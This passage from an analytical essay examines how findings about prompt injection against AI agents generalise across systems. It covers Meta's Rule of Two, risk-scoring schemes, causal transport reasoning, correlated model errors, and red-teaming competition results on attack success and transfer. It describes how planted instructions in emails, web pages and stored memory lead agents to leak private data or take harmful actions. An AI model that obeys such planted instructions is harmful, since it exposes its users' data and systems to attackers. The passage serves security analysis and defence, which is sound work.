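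Willison's definition covers only the theft of data. If an agent follows an instruction in an email and deletes the user's files, nothing has left the computer. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
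- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant. A spam email tells Email-Bot to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment with no real mail, the model may obey but has nothing of value to send. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks every draft, the model may collect the private mail but can't send it to the attacker.

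The rule applies to sessions rather than products, and an agent can safely move from one pair of properties to another within a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An attacker's text from the web would still be in the session, but the agent could no longer send anything out. An analyst who listed everything the product can do would wrongly put it in the class. An analyst who checked each session separately could wrongly exclude a product with persistent memory, because text that an attacker plants in one session may return in another, as Jin and colleagues argued about OpenClaw.

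Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for including changes of state. He objected that Meta's diagram marked combining untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state as "safe", because an agent with both can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts under the rule, so an agent without such access can only affect systems that don't matter much to its user's security. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

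Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but partly by definition. If every system where an agent could do serious damage counts as sensitive, then an agent without access to sensitive systems can't do serious damage. Anyone who uses the rule to define a class therefore has to decide in advance which systems are sensitive.

The two definitions also produce different classes. An agent that reads customers' emails and can delete company records, but can't send anything out, has all three of Meta's properties but only two parts of the trifecta. It is at risk of sabotage but not of data theft, so an analyst has to name the harm before asking which systems are exposed to it.

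### Grading autonomy and tool risk

In the trifecta, each feature is either present or absent. Two schemes from 2026 also grade agents by how much they can do and how freely they can do it.

Dutta and Moharir give each agent an autonomy level and a tier for its riskiest tool, with higher numbers for more freedom and more dangerous tools. Seven of their 13 agents were at autonomy level A3 or higher and tool tier T4 or higher, which they treat as a reason to review an agent sooner, not as a judgement that it is unsafe. They also calculate an overall score from autonomy, tool risk, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance, such as missing logs or approvals. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71 out of 100. When they used a different formula, the ranking was similar (a rank correlation of 0.73), but only 46 per cent of the agents kept the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High".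 Which agents belong to a "high-risk" class would therefore depend heavily on the formula.

Liu and colleagues score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, permitted actions, data sensitivity and the ways data can leave. An agent falls in the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. Their typical decision-support system averages only 1.42 but falls in the highest tier because it may handle regulated data.

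The paper describes its scores as illustrative, and at least one looks wrong. Agents that carry out purchases and payments receive a 1 for the actions they may take, but the rubric reserves that score for systems that only read or advise. It describes a 3 as "full transaction execution authority". A 3 would move these agents from the middle tier to the top one.

A risk tier can help a company decide how much oversight an agent needs, but it is a poor class to generalise across. The decision-support system is in the top tier because of its data, while a typical tool-using agent is there because it can reach other companies' systems and has many ways to send data out. A successful attack on one would be no reason to expect the same attack to work on the other.

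The features in these schemes are more useful when an analyst sorts them by their role in an attack. Their roles in data theft through prompt injection are as follows.

| Feature | What it does in the attack | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Brings the attacker's instruction to the model | The attack can't start |
| Access to private data | Gives the agent something worth stealing | The agent has nothing to reveal |
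| A way to send data out | Delivers the data to the attacker | The data stays where it is |
| High autonomy | Lets the agent finish before anyone checks | A person may stop the attack or approve it by mistake |
| High-risk tools | Increase the damage a hijacked agent can do | Data can still leave through a minor tool, such as one that loads images |
| Persistent memory | Carries instructions or private data into later sessions | The attack has to finish within one session |

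Data theft requires a system that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out. Autonomy, high-risk tools and memory affect how likely the theft is or how much damage it does, so an analyst should record them for each system but not make them conditions of membership in the class.

### The membership test

An analyst can test whether a feature is necessary by imagining the system without it and asking whether the risk could still arise. If it could not, the feature belongs in the definition of the class. Other features may affect severity but do not decide membership. A target belongs to the class if it has all the necessary features at the same time.

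Makers have in effect run this test on real products. Willison reports that they promptly fixed almost all the data leaks on his list, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. After such a fix, a product no longer belongs to the class, even though it has the same label and model and still reads private data and untrusted content.

The test can mislead when an agent has several features that do the same job. Suppose an agent can send email and open web addresses. If the analyst removes only one of these tools, data can still leave through the other, so testing one tool at a time would suggest that neither matters. The analyst has to remove the whole function, in this case every way to send data out. This is harder than it sounds, because even a link that the user clicks can carry data.

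An analyst should keep a system in the class even if it has a filter that tries to detect malicious instructions. The filter makes an attack less likely to succeed, so it may explain a lower rate of successful attacks, but it does not remove any of the features that define the class, because untrusted content still reaches the model whenever the filter fails. Willison describes a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences by repeatedly adjusting their attacks to each one, although most of the defences were originally reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

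The next table applies the test to four systems. The risk is that instructions hidden in outside material make the agent send its user's private data to an attacker. The configurations are assumed for the example, and a real product may differ.

| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent on the user's computer | Files, stored conversations, email | Web pages, incoming email | Messages, web requests, commands | Yes |
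| Cloud-hosted derivative of that agent | Only what the user uploads or connects | Web pages | Messages, web requests | Yes, once the user gives it private data |
| Browser agent | Pages on which the user is logged in | Any page it visits | Forms, web addresses | Yes when logged in, usually not when logged out |
| Enterprise workflow with human approval | Customer records | Customers' emails | Replies that an employee must approve | Only if data can leave without effective approval |

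The cloud-hosted derivative shares code with the personal agent, but it is not in the class until its user supplies private data. An attacker might still use an installation without private data to send spam, but that is a separate risk that applies to a different class of systems.

Whether the browser agent belongs to the class can change several times a day as the user logs in and out. The agent is usually outside the class when logged out, but not always, because private data can reach it by another route. Willison describes an optional Atlas feature that stores details of the user's browsing for later use. An analyst would have to check whether the agent can access those details when it is logged out.

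In the enterprise workflow, the approval step has to cover every channel through which the agent can send data out. If an employee approves each email but the agent can open web addresses freely, data can leave without approval. The analyst also needs to know which actions the company permits, which a list of the agent's accounts does not show. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Human approval can also depend on a setting, since some products let the agent approve its own actions. "Enterprise workflow with human approval" therefore describes one configuration, and the analyst should confirm that the description still applies.

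### The reference class problem

Even with careful definitions, one case can belong to two classes that support different conclusions. John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures could be true, so a doctor advising an Englishman with consumption would get opposite answers depending on which group the doctor used.

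Agents raise the same problem. Suppose tests found that data theft was possible in nine of ten OpenClaw derivatives but only two of ten cloud-hosted agents (these numbers are invented). A new cloud-hosted OpenClaw derivative belongs to both groups, so the estimated chance that data theft is possible in it could be 90 or 20 per cent.

An analyst who looks only at cloud-hosted derivatives may find just one tested product that is both. Each further criterion, such as the model, tools or settings, would make the group more like the target but leave fewer tested systems in it. With enough criteria, the group contains only the target, which nobody has tested. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For agents, even broad classes may lack such statistics, and two equally narrow classes can still support different conclusions.

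Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this problem affect other informative accounts of probability, not just the frequency accounts with which philosophers often associated it. Calling the estimate a degree of belief doesn't remove the problem, because a reasonable degree of belief about the new derivative still depends on which facts about it the analyst considers.

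Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, the derivative has only conditional probabilities of being at risk: one given that it shares OpenClaw's code, another given that it runs in the cloud, and another given that it has all three parts of the trifecta. These don't contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that his solution does not settle which of them should guide a decision.

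Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem becomes easier to manage when someone makes systematic predictions about many individuals at once. An analyst who has examined a single agent lacks that advantage and has to choose the class on other grounds.

This freedom to choose the class is easy to abuse. In the forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a writer complained that one can almost always choose a class to get the result one wants, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem before 2022. An analyst could implicate a competitor by defining the class as "agents that store conversations in the cloud", or protect a product by limiting the class to agents that run shell commands.

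As with predictions about a single case, the best protection is to commit in advance, which here means deriving the defining features from the mechanism before checking which products have them. For data theft, defining the class by cloud storage of conversations fails the membership test, and so does defining it by the ability to run shell commands, because an agent can leak private data without either.

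The definition still leaves room for interpretation because terms like "private data" are vague. Meta describes a hypothetical research assistant that has no access to private information beyond what the user types in the initial request. If that request counts as private data, the assistant and many other research tools have all three parts of the trifecta. Otherwise, they may all fall outside the class. The analyst should settle such questions in writing and ask a second person to sort the products using only the written definition. If another reasonable reading of a feature would change the conclusion, the analyst should report both results.

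## What carries a finding from one system to another

A system can meet the definition of a class without behaving like the one studied. Two agents may both have the lethal trifecta, yet one may obey planted instructions far more often. To extend a finding to another system, an analyst needs a reason to expect the same result there. The reason may be that the two systems share a component, that the same causal steps occur in both, or only that they look alike.

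### Components, mechanisms and resemblance

A shared component is the strongest reason to expect a finding from one system to hold in another, as long as that component causes the problem and both systems use it in the same way. For example, if a commercial derivative of OpenClaw contains the unpatched code, it has the one-click flaw, and no test attack is needed to confirm this. An attacker may still be unable to reach the flaw if the maker has put a login page or a filter in front of it.

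The shared component can also be a model or a standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, warns that a flaw in a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could quickly reach every application built on it. It describes a similar danger from weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol.

Two agents that run on the same model may not share a weakness, because developers often adapt models to particular tasks. Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether decision-makers who share components are more likely to give the same people a bad result. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model built to be adapted, gave mixed results, and the method of adaptation made a significant difference.

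A finding can carry over between systems with different components if they share a mechanism. In the attack that Jin and colleagues described for OpenClaw, an attacker's text enters a conversation, the scaffold stores it, a later session loads it, and the model follows it. An agent with different code, a database instead of text files and another company's model could fail through the same four steps. The analyst has to show that each step occurs in the target system. If users must confirm every new memory, for instance, the attack may fail at the second step.

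Surface resemblance is the weakest reason to extend a finding from one system to another. Two products may both be marketed as personal agents and answer through WhatsApp, but the attack on stored memory depends on neither fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. Such an argument is weak if the accepted similarities are irrelevant to the further one. Resemblance can still help an analyst decide which product to test next.

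Two systems can seem more alike than they are when the same term is used for both. "Human oversight" could describe a test in which trained reviewers read every draft and a product in which users click "allow", though the two have little else in common. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an example from legal research. Vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries. Reynolds recommends comparing the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of any two studies before joining their conclusions.

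More observations of the same kind may not help. Reynolds draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. Every one also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, if every agent that has failed so far was a personal agent that loaded its memory automatically, the failures fit both "personal agents fail" and "agents that load memory automatically fail". The analyst can separate the two hypotheses only by testing a system that has one property but not the other.

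In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extending causal findings from one population to another, the philosopher Daniel Steel uses the term "simple induction" for assuming that a finding carries over unless there is some reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this rule would make extrapolation easiest to justify where analysts are most ignorant, because analysts who know little about a target know of few differences between it and the original case.

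### The transport formula

Even where a mechanism is the same, its effect may be larger in one system than in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can correct for this. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong there. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, researchers can weight the results for each age group by New York's ages:

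P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

Here y is the outcome and z is the condition that differs between the populations. do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately, as in an experiment, rather than observing it. P refers to the population studied and P∗ to the target. In words, the analyst takes the probability of the outcome under each condition in the population studied, multiplies it by how common that condition is in the target, and adds up the results.

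For an agent, x might be a malicious instruction planted in a web page, y harm to the user, and z whether the agent's actions require human approval. In an invented example, testers plant such an instruction in every session. Harm follows in 30 per cent of sessions where approval is not required and 2 per cent where it is. Approval is not required in 90 per cent of sessions in the case and 20 per cent in the target.

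| System | Approval off | Approval on | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 0.9 × 30% = 27% | 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% | 27.2% |
| Target | 0.2 × 30% = 6% | 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% | 7.6% |

Applying the overall figure from the case to the target would give a result about 3.6 times too high, even though the attack works exactly the same way in both systems.

The formula holds if the probability of harm under each condition is the same in both systems, and if x does not change z. Pearl and Bareinboim express the first requirement with a causal diagram in which a marker, S, has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. A set of conditions z is "S-admissible" if, once x is fixed and z is known, S gives no further information about y. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations, and the analyst has to defend that assumption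 with knowledge from outside the data.

Small failures of these requirements can cause large errors. If users of the target system approve most requests without reading them, harm might follow in 10 per cent of sessions with approval instead of 2 per cent. The true figure for the target would then be 14 per cent, but the formula would still give 7.6 per cent.

The planted instruction might also change whether approval is on, for example by making the agent send so many requests that annoyed users switch approval off. The analyst then has to use the share of sessions with approval off during an attack. If that share rose from 20 to 50 per cent and the two original rates of harm still applied, harm would occur in 16 per cent of sessions.

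Generalising is also difficult when the analyst can observe only a stand-in for the condition that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. The researchers may have to adjust their result if New Yorkers are older than people in Los Angeles, but they should not if New Yorkers are the same age and learn languages earlier. Figures on language skills alone can't show which is true. An analyst who knows how many customers pay for a business plan, but not how many of them use approval, has the same problem.

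Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. Reweighting deals only with the first.

| What differs | Example from agents | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How common a condition is | Approval is off in 90 per cent of one agent's sessions and 20 per cent of another's | The analyst can reweight the results |
| How strongly a condition changes the effect | Users of one agent read approval requests, and users of another don't | Reweighting gives the wrong figure until someone measures the difference |
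| Which causal steps exist | One agent can open any web address, and another has no way to send data out | The effect may not occur in the target at all |

An unverified account of a single incident supplies none of the formula's inputs. A report that an agent forwarded someone's private mail doesn't give the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, the rate of harm with approval on, or the share of the target's users who have it on. Even a careful test of only one setting would leave a large gap. Suppose testers measured the 30 per cent rate of harm without approval exactly but never tested the agent with approval on. The 20 per cent of the target's sessions without approval would contribute 6 percentage points of harm, and the rest could contribute anything from 0 to 80, so the target's rate could be anywhere from 6 to 86 per cent.

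The analyst can take a possible mechanism from such an account, and perhaps the direction of an effect. If approval reduced harm in the case by giving a person the chance to stop a bad action, it will probably reduce harm in the target too. But the direction can reverse. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one school system but hurt them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help. Similarly, a long memory might make one agent safer because it keeps the user's warning never to obey emails, and another less safe because it keeps the attacker's instruction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends similar restraint even for proper experiments, and treats a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

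### The extrapolator's circle

To extend a finding by its mechanism, an analyst has to know that the mechanism also operates in the target. But an analyst who already knew exactly how harm arises in the target would not need the case. Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle". Critics of animal experiments had similarly argued that scientists can't know rats are a good model for people without already knowing how the substance being tested affects people.

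Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the system they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that matters. Where possible, they choose a late stage that every effect has to pass through, because a relevant difference at an earlier stage should show up there too.

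His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and scientists could not ethically feed people the poison. Instead, they compared how the three species process it. As Trott recounts, the first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice were very effective at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. The scientists also found the same kind of genetic damage in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for humans without observing the whole process in a person.

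An analyst could study a hosted agent in a similar way. Suppose that in the original case, an instruction on a web page made an agent put private data into a web address and open it. The analyst creates an ordinary account with the target and publishes a page containing a harmless instruction to open a second page, whose address includes a made-up code word. The analyst then asks the agent to summarise the first page. If the second page's server records a request containing the code word, outside text has passed through every stage up to the outgoing request. The analyst has stolen nothing and has learned little about the agent's internal design. The analyst relies on the original case for the remaining step, that an agent steered in this way will also send private data.

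That step may not hold, because a model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse to reveal a password. A negative result doesn't prove much either, since the agent might obey a differently worded instruction. The test is also close to a direct test of the target, so a sceptic could argue that the circle has returned. But it is safer than a real attack, and the analyst learned where to look from the case. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has doubted whether even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

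Comparative process tracing also supports only a limited kind of conclusion. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's "extrapolation theorem" concerns whether a cause raises the chance of an effect in the target, not by how much. Provided the cause doesn't also lower that chance by another path, it matters in the target if and only if the mechanism is intact in at least some of the target's members. The theorem therefore gives the same conclusion whether one in a thousand installations of an agent lets every step of an attack through or all of them do.

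Russo objects that even a successful inference of this kind doesn't identify the target's mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. This matters when choosing a fix, because a filter on web pages would stop an attack that enters through a page but not one that causes the same leaks through email.

The scientists studying aflatoxin already had data on people who had eaten it and developed cancer, and wanted to know whether it was the cause. Khosrowi objects that policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. If nobody has ever handed out mosquito nets in a region, no statistics can show whether people there would hang them over their beds or fish with them. Likewise, a company that plans to give its agent access to email next month has no logs of attacks through email.

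Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use the nets. Analysts of agents often have an advantage over economists, who cannot copy a region to experiment on it. The analysts can install an open-source agent, connect it to a dummy mailbox and attack it. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed product that has not yet launched. They can still ask employees whether they would read each approval request, although people may overestimate their own diligence.

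### Support factors

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that a policy rarely produces its effect alone. The place that adopts it must also have the right support factors, other conditions the policy needs in order to work, as a match needs oxygen to light. An experiment in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in small classes. California then reduced class sizes across the state, but it lacked two support factors, enough qualified teachers and enough classrooms. The results were disappointing, although small classes may have helped there too.

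Cartwright and Hardie would have an analyst ask whether the cause can play the same role in the target system and whether its support factors are present there. For data theft by a planted instruction, the support factors include the two that define the class, which are access to private data and a way to send it out. Others are less obvious: the user has to send the agent to the page, the instruction has to remain after any shortening of the text, and the model has to follow it. Listing these conditions helps guard against exaggeration, because a dramatic incident often depended on several that the person reporting it didn't think to mention.

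*How to Move across the Boundaries?* (陳, 2015) reports Steel's complaint that Cartwright's approach is nothing more than simple induction. The complaint is fair if an analyst only checks that the target has the same support factors as the case and assumes that the cause works the same way there. The target may contain an obstacle that the case never had, such as a rule that blocks all web addresses outside the company. But Cartwright and Hardie also ask for evidence that the cause can play the same role in the target. Steel adds practical advice about where to look for that evidence, so an analyst can use the support factors to decide what to check and process tracing to decide where.

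Political scientists have made a similar proposal for case studies. In *Going beyond the single case*, Beach, Camacho and Siewert (2022) compare cases to test how far a claim about a causal process extends. For agents, this would mean following the same attack through a second and third system and recording the step at which it stops.

### Shared models and repeated findings

If two agents share a model, finding a weakness in one makes it more likely that the other has it too. For the same reason, finding it in the second adds less evidence about agents in general. The correlation r between systems can describe both effects. It is 0 if the systems are independent and 1 if they always agree. Let p be the probability that any one system has the weakness. Once an analyst has found it in one system, the probability that a second has it is p + r(1 − p).

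The same correlation reduces the value of repeated tests. If n systems are independent, the variance of their average result is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the covariances of all the pairs. The n systems are then worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

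independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. The next table assumes that p is 30 per cent and that the analyst tests six systems.

| Correlation r | Chance that a second system has the weakness, given the first | Effective number of systems out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 1.1 |

Studying more systems of the same kind soon adds very little evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that, for any positive correlation r, the effective number of systems can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand systems would count for less than two independent ones.

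Nobody has measured the correlation between the six related products that Wang, Gao and colleagues tested, but suppose it is 0.5. The six would then count as only about 1.7 independent systems. If all six failed, the uniform prior used earlier for a single case would give an estimated failure rate for the class of about 0.73, with a 95 per cent interval starting at 0.26. Six independent systems that all failed would give 0.88, with an interval starting at 0.59. The calculation is rough because the formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the exact interpretation also depends on the systems' errors having equal variances. The correction matters only for conclusions about agents beyond the six, since Wang, Gao and colleagues tested those six directly.

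Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An analyst therefore can't assume that two models are independent just because they have different brand names.

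In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective sample size was only 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have led to fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and items that were hard for everyone explained only about 7 per cent of that gap.

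Correlations between models vary with the task and the models compared, and the same two model families can correlate strongly in one study and weakly in another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of models over 62 tasks, but a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

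An average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on a mixed set of questions and found an average correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1 per cent of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3 per cent. The gap remained when only one model from each provider was included.

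None of these studies measured attacks on agents, and a model's errors in a quiz may be a poor guide to whether it obeys a planted instruction. The formula uses the correlation between two agents' weaknesses, so neither 0.39 nor 0.77 should be used in it. The studies do show that agents on different models can't be assumed to provide independent evidence. Most prominent agents rely on three model families.

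Research on "algorithmic monoculture" studies what happens when many decision-makers depend on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate in each individual case. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers' choices had been independent. The effects on people are disputed, however, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere.

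For a risk assessment, the correlation between failures matters even if the analyst knows every system's exact failure rate. Suppose 100 agents each fail on 2 per cent of days. If they fail independently, about two fail on a typical day. If every failure comes from a fault in a model they share, none fail on 98 days out of 100 and all 100 fail on the other two. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about financial agents, using models whose numbers are also illustrative. A test of one agent could establish the 2 per cent rate, but not whether the agents fail independently or together.

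## What changes when the underlying model changes

Two agents with the same scaffold, permissions and user can still differ in how often attackers succeed, because they run on different models. Public competitions provide the best evidence on the size of this difference, because many people attack many models in the same scenarios.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

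Each scenario opened in the middle of a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. The participant controlled one piece of outside material that the agent was about to read, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. The agents used specialised tools in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a graphical interface in 8.

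The study's attack success rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Over the whole competition, that comes to 3.2 per cent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8 per cent.

Every model failed at least once, but failure rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An analyst who had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro could have predicted that the other twelve models would sometimes obey planted instructions, but would have greatly overestimated how often Opus 4.5 did so by assuming the same rate. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the rates (four others belonged to a pilot round), but against Opus 4.5 in only 13.

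The size of the gap depends partly on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. By this measure, which ignores whether the reply concealed the action, Gemini's rate was only about 5 to 16 times as high. This comparison matters more to a company worried about deleted files, because disclosing a deletion doesn't restore them.

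A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how often attacks on it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the benchmark, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. The developer was a better predictor, since the Claude and GPT models had notably low rates.

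These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would often have to guess. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any separate filters. Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This may have raised some of their rates, but it can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's, because that model ran with extended reasoning. Participants chose which models to attack, though they didn't know the models' names. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity.

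### Asymmetric transfer

Dziemian and colleagues then tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model would work on others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two more. Models that couldn't process images received only the 2,449 attacks that didn't require images. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally succeeded against.

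| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | Same model | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 0 per cent for Qwen3 VL may be rounded, so at most one of its 276 attacks worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack that beats a robust model exploits a weakness most models share, while vulnerable models also fall for simpler attacks that robust ones resist.

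Differences in attack strength and model resistance can't be the whole explanation. If they were, every attack that beat Opus 4.5 would also have beaten every less robust model, and some didn't. This is partly due to chance, because the same attack often failed when the researchers reran it on the model it had already beaten. Some attacks probably also exploited weaknesses specific to particular models.

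An agent that runs a robust model is a good least-likely case, meaning one where an attack is least expected to succeed. If an attack succeeds on an agent that runs Opus 4.5, similar agents on other models are probably vulnerable to it too. Success on an agent that runs Qwen3 VL is very weak evidence that the attack would work on the same agent with Opus 4.5. Failed attacks are more informative on less robust models. An attack that fails on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, may still work on many others, so the failure doesn't show that agents on those models are safe.

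The drawback is that a robust model takes many more attempts to attack successfully. At the competition's rates, an attacker needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An analyst who can make only a small number of attempts may find no successful attacks on the robust model and be unable to tell whether the agent is safe or the attacks were poor.

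The researchers reran only attacks that had already succeeded against one model, so the transfer rates don't describe attacks in general. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. The rates for attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks, so chance alone could shift the rate for any one target by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

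The same asymmetry appeared among older models in an earlier competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming competition, which Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attacks that beat the more robust models again tended to work on the less robust ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The results of the two competitions are not fully independent, because the same company ran both on the same platform.

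In a 2025 contest, every model failed in every scenario. Opus 4.5 held out in 24 of 37 scenarios in a later contest. Models may have improved, but the contests also differed. The earlier contest let users attack the agent directly and over several turns, and it drew roughly 80,000 attempts per model, compared with about 12,000 against Opus 4.5.

Other evidence suggests that attacks often don't transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) reran 2,809 attacks on 14 models to test whether they would make an agent send an unauthorised payment. Only 83 beat any model, 71 of those beat just one or two, and none beat more than five. Attacks that got an agent to request a payment transferred much more readily than attacks that got a payment completed. A company that switched models to escape a known attack would probably succeed, as *APort Vault* points out, but it would gain no general protection. These results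 conflict less with the Arena's than they appear to, because attacks on vulnerable models transferred poorly to robust ones there too. An analyst should expect a finding to transfer widely only if the attack has already beaten a robust model.

### OpenClaw under different models

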